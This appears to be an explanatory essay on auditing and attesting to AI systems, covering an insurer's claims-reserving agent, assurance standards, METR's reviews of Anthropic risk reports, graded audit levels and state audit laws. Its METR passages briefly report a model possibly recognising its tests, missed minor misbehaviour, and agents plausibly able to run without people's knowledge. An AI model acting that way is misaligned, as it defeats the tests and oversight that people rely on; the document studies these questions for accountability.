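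The insurer's easiest solution is to replace the agent's figure with one from a documented method. If the insurer refuses, the auditor has to qualify the opinion, giving it "except for" the battery reserve, or disclaim an opinion if the possible effects are pervasive. The NAIC's instructions similarly let the actuary qualify an opinion for items they can't judge, or give no opinion at all. None of this would be necessary if any possible error in the battery reserve were immaterial.

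The actuary should disclose the extent of any reliance on the agent, which is slight for car claims and could be heavy for battery claims. A clean audit report would normally not mention the agent. The actuary and the audit firm are each responsible for errors in their own opinion. If the actuary disclaims responsibility for the $40 million, they have to name the managers who chose it, because nobody can discipline software.

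### What an assurance report on an AI system requires

The insurer might prefer to buy an agent that someone has already checked. The IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) is the general international standard for assurance on subjects other than past financial information. It requires a practitioner to establish that certain conditions are met before accepting the work.

Attestation requires suitable criteria, meaning benchmarks for judging the subject. They must be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, and the report's intended users need access to them. Criteria are reliable if they would lead different practitioners to similar conclusions.

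The practitioner must also expect to get the evidence needed to support the conclusion. If a developer's terms would restrict the work so much that the practitioner expects to disclaim a conclusion, the practitioner must refuse the engagement unless the law requires the engagement. If the practitioner later cannot get enough evidence, this is a scope limitation, as in an audit.

The practitioner must be independent, and the team must be competent. The lead partner can use AI experts, but needs to know enough about the subject to accept responsibility for the conclusion. Practitioners who aren't accountants can use the standard if they follow equally demanding rules on ethics and quality control. An organisation that specialises in testing AI could therefore issue these reports, but it would need to build quality controls like an audit firm's.

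The US equivalent is under revision. The proposed rules would apply to engagements beginning on or after 15 June 2029 (Bramwell 2026, *AICPA Seeks Public Comment on Proposed Updates to Attestation Standards*).

### Three claims a developer might make

| Claim | Suitable criteria now? | What a clean report would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| We followed our process for releasing models | Yes, if the process is specific | Whether the process catches bad models |
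| Our model scored 94% on this test | Yes, if the test, settings and scoring are fixed | Whether the test resembles the user's work |
| Our model is safe | No | |

**The process.** A developer's policy to "test every model thoroughly" is not a reliable criterion, because one practitioner might consider forty hours of testing thorough and another might not. A better policy would have a separate team try 500 listed requests on every version, and require the head of safety to approve any version that fails more than five. A practitioner can check the records of each release to see whether this happened. But a developer that writes its own criteria can leave out the tests it would fail, so the practitioner also has to consider whether the criteria are complete and neutral.

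A practitioner can check the score by running the test again. If the test has 1,000 questions and the model has a 94% chance of answering each question correctly on each run, its score will typically vary by about 0.75 percentage points between runs. A second score of 93.3% would therefore be consistent with the claim. The practitioner should also ask how many times the developer ran the test, because the best of twenty runs would typically score about 95.4%. Reporting only that run would be misleading, even though the score is real.

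**Safety.** Before anyone can attest that a model is safe, someone has to decide which harms count, how likely they can acceptably be and which uses the claim covers. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) reports that there is little agreement about the key risks and that tests that measure what assessors want are very hard to build. This could change, as practitioners already give reasonable assurance in aviation and nuclear power, where engineers and regulators have spent decades developing detailed standards.

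For now, a practitioner can attest to a narrower claim, such as that testers using a stated method failed in 2,000 attempts to get instructions from the model for any of fifty listed weapons. This is a test result, and shortening it to "safe" would be misleading.

These reports can also go out of date quickly. Under ISAE 3000, the practitioner has no duty to do further work after the report's date, even if the developer updates the model a week later.

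### Agreed-upon procedures

A practitioner can also carry out agreed-upon procedures, which means performing steps agreed with the client and reporting the findings without expressing a conclusion. ISAE 3000 does not treat this as assurance, and the IAASB has a separate standard for it, ISRS 4400.

For the insurer's agent, a report might read:

> We gave version 4.2 of the agent 300 settled claims, chosen at random, with only the information available a year after each accident. Its estimate was within 20% of the final cost in 262 cases and less than half the final cost in 9.

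The practitioner doesn't have to decide whether this makes the agent good enough, and so needs no criteria for "good enough". The actuary can decide that for the insurer's own purpose. An actuary who cares only about the total reserve may accept nine large errors, but a claims manager who uses the estimates to settle individual cases may not.

The weakness is that the client helps choose the procedures. A vendor could choose 300 easy car claims, and the practitioner would still report the results accurately. Readers therefore have to judge the procedures as well as the findings, which is hard for a small insurer without AI specialists.

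I think agreed-upon procedures reports are currently the most useful kind for many buyers. They give actuaries facts to use in their own validation and are hard to mistake for a guarantee.

### What ISO 42001 and SOC 2 cover

AI vendors are more likely to offer an ISO 42001 certificate or a SOC 2 report. Both mainly concern how the vendor runs its business.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to manage its AI. The organisation has to assess risks, consider effects on people, monitor its systems and correct problems, and a certification body checks whether it does. The certificate doesn't approve any particular model and may cover only some of the vendor's activities, so a buyer should read its stated scope.

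A SOC 2 report is an accountant's attestation, although vendors often call it a certificate. It always covers controls over security, and the vendor can add availability, confidentiality, privacy and processing integrity. Like a SOC 1 report, it can be type 1 or type 2.

Processing integrity sounds closest to what an actuary needs, because it concerns whether processing is complete, valid, accurate and timely. But the accountant might test only whether the vendor's system processed every claim file and returned each answer to the right customer. Those controls would have worked even if the agent read a file correctly but predicted $50,000 for a claim that will cost $500,000.

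These documents can still help the insurer, which is sending medical records to the agent and needs to know that the vendor protects them. But neither document supports the $40 million estimate for battery claims.

### What outside reviewers of AI developers have found

Outside reviewers have examined safety claims by some of the most advanced AI developers, though usually not under accountants' standards. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, has written some of the most detailed reviews.

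In October 2025, METR (2025) reviewed a report by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic argued that there was a very low but not negligible risk of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 acting on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. METR read the unredacted report and a draft internal review, sent Anthropic written questions and interviewed key employees. It agreed with Anthropic's assessment.

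METR (2026) came to the same view of Claude Opus 4.6 in March, but found several of the supporting claims weak. It thought the model might have recognised some of Anthropic's tests, and it noted minor misbehaviour that those tests had missed. Anthropic had given METR the unredacted report and answered more than two dozen questions. METR was more confident because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident, but Anthropic did not have that evidence when it decided to release the model.

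In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Part of the evidence was a staff survey that METR considered too small and poorly framed, and in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on Anthropic's report.

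A practitioner's assurance conclusion on this report would have depended on how they framed the subject. METR accepted that the risk was very low, but not that the report showed it. A short certificate about the level of risk could have been favourable without mentioning the faulty survey.

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI provided their most capable internal models, the models' raw reasoning and other non-public information. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the main finding was that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start running on a small scale without people's knowledge.

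The deepest access came with the tightest limits on what METR could publish. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the report and extensive internal data. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and say which ones depended on redacted evidence.

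Like financial auditors, METR doesn't publish the evidence behind its reviews. Readers of those reviews mostly have to trust METR, whereas readers of a financial audit know which standards the auditors followed, and a regulator can inspect the auditors' files.

METR has also been open about its independence. It was not paid for its pre-release review of Claude Mythos 5.2, for which it had API access and some information from Anthropic. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text (METR, 2026). Working without a fee removes one common source of pressure. Anthropic's right to edit is harder to reconcile with independence, although reviewers normally let companies correct factual mistakes.

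### Graded levels of assurance

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, proposed four AI Assurance Levels for audits of leading developers. The cost estimates are rough.

| Level | Access | Time and cost | Example of a conclusion | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Running the model, plus some internal documents | Weeks to a few months, $300,000–$600,000 | Testers found no evidence that the model reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Gaps between documents and practice |
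| 2 | Some internal access, records and staff interviews | Months, $1 million or more | The auditor reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release rules | Problems outside the sample, sophisticated fraud |
| 3 | All models, decisions and relevant staff | Years, several million dollars a year | The company has no undisclosed training runs above a set size | Deception that defeats the monitoring |
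| 4 | Tamper-evident records and surprise inspections | Continuous, several million dollars a year | The company is complying even if it is trying to cheat | Unknown methods of evasion |

They recommended level 1 for advanced AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They considered levels 3 and 4 infeasible in January 2026, but thought level 3 might be possible in early 2027 and level 4 later that year if serious investment began soon.

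Level 1 "limited assurance" isn't the same as limited assurance under ISAE 3000. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that such work wouldn't count as an audit under some other fields' standards. A practitioner using ISAE 3000 would also need suitable criteria, which more access doesn't provide.

The proposal's best feature may be that it requires examining the whole company. A developer has many versions of its models, including some only its own staff use. An auditor who examined only the public version could correctly report that it is well controlled while a more dangerous one runs inside the company with fewer safeguards.

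This matters less to an actuary who uses one version for one purpose. Even a level 4 audit wouldn't show whether $40 million is enough to cover battery claims, because it would address a different question.

### What the law requires

In July 2026, Illinois enacted the first US state law requiring independent audits of leading AI developers. The requirement applies from January 2028, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). It covers companies that develop the most advanced models and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Latham & Watkins found nothing comparable in California's or New York's laws.

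Under the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315*, the auditor assesses the developer's internal controls and reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's safety requirements. The lead auditor signs to certify the results. The developer can pay the auditor, but not on terms that depend on the findings, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. A developer that fails to arrange an audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that.

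The audit covers a developer's compliance, not whether its models are safe. The developer must also follow its own published safety framework, so a vague framework would be easier to satisfy and harder to audit.

The auditor is entitled to all reasonably necessary materials, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes, but the developer may restrict copying and note-taking and require the auditor to read documents on its premises. These limits could make it hard for the auditor to also follow ISAE 3000, which requires records that would let an experienced practitioner understand the evidence and results. The auditor and developer could agree to keep the auditor's files in a secure room at the developer's office.

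California has started by regulating the auditors. Under a law the governor signed in September, a state agency has until January 2028 to set criteria for designating independent verification organisations, but developers don't have to hire one (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a recognised standard would be relevant but not conclusive. A companion law creates a register of AI auditors and bars unregistered ones from offering audits, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. Virginia has asked a commission to recommend how to license AI auditors.

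BSA, a software industry group, called California's framework premature. That worry is reasonable if the state designates auditors before anyone has agreed on what they should measure. But auditors may need practice before good criteria can emerge, and the law calls for the agency to draw on existing assurance standards where practicable.

### Can anyone attest to more than the process?

Some people would limit attestation to a developer's process. Models change constantly, and a sound release process still applies to the next version, while a test score describes only the version tested. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that models are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. Accountants also have long experience of testing whether organisations follow their own rules.

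This is a good argument for including the process in an audit, but not for auditing the process alone, because an AI developer, like a pricing service, can follow every procedure and still have a bad model. A practitioner can also attest to a score on a fixed test, as long as the report names the version.

### Are good results enough?

Others argue that only results matter. Regulators approve drugs whose mechanisms nobody fully understands when large trials show they work. Actuaries have relied on closed models for decades. Interpretability tools have also been little help so far in predicting what a model will do.

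This argument is convincing for the car claims, because the insurer has thousands of similar claims and learns their cost within three years. The same approach fails for batteries, and it is weakest for catastrophes. A model with a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe in a year would get through its first five weeks without one about 99% of the time. An early period without incidents is still some evidence of safety, because smaller incidents would probably come first, but it can't justify the original decision to release the model.

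### Does an auditor need to see inside?

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper and colleagues argued that auditors need to do more than send a model requests and read its answers. An auditor with access to the model's internal numbers can search more efficiently for requests that make it misbehave, or retrain it to reveal abilities that don't normally show. They also wanted auditors to see material such as the model's training data, its documentation and the developer's own test results.

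Later work has supported some of this more than the rest. *Frontier AI Auditing*, to which Casper also contributed, accepts that auditors can learn something useful at level 1 mostly by running the model, and calls for deeper access for stronger conclusions. Poor results from interpretability tools weaken the case for access to a model's internal numbers, although those numbers may still help auditors find rare failures.

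The case for access to the developer's records and staff is stronger. METR found the error in Anthropic's survey by examining the evidence behind a claim, and testing the model would not have revealed it. Records can also show whether the developer reported only its best test results.

An actuary with good independent evidence about the reserve can do without most of this. Someone attesting to a developer's claim usually can't, even if the claim is only a test score, because they need evidence from the developer's own systems to confirm that the version they tested is the one customers use.
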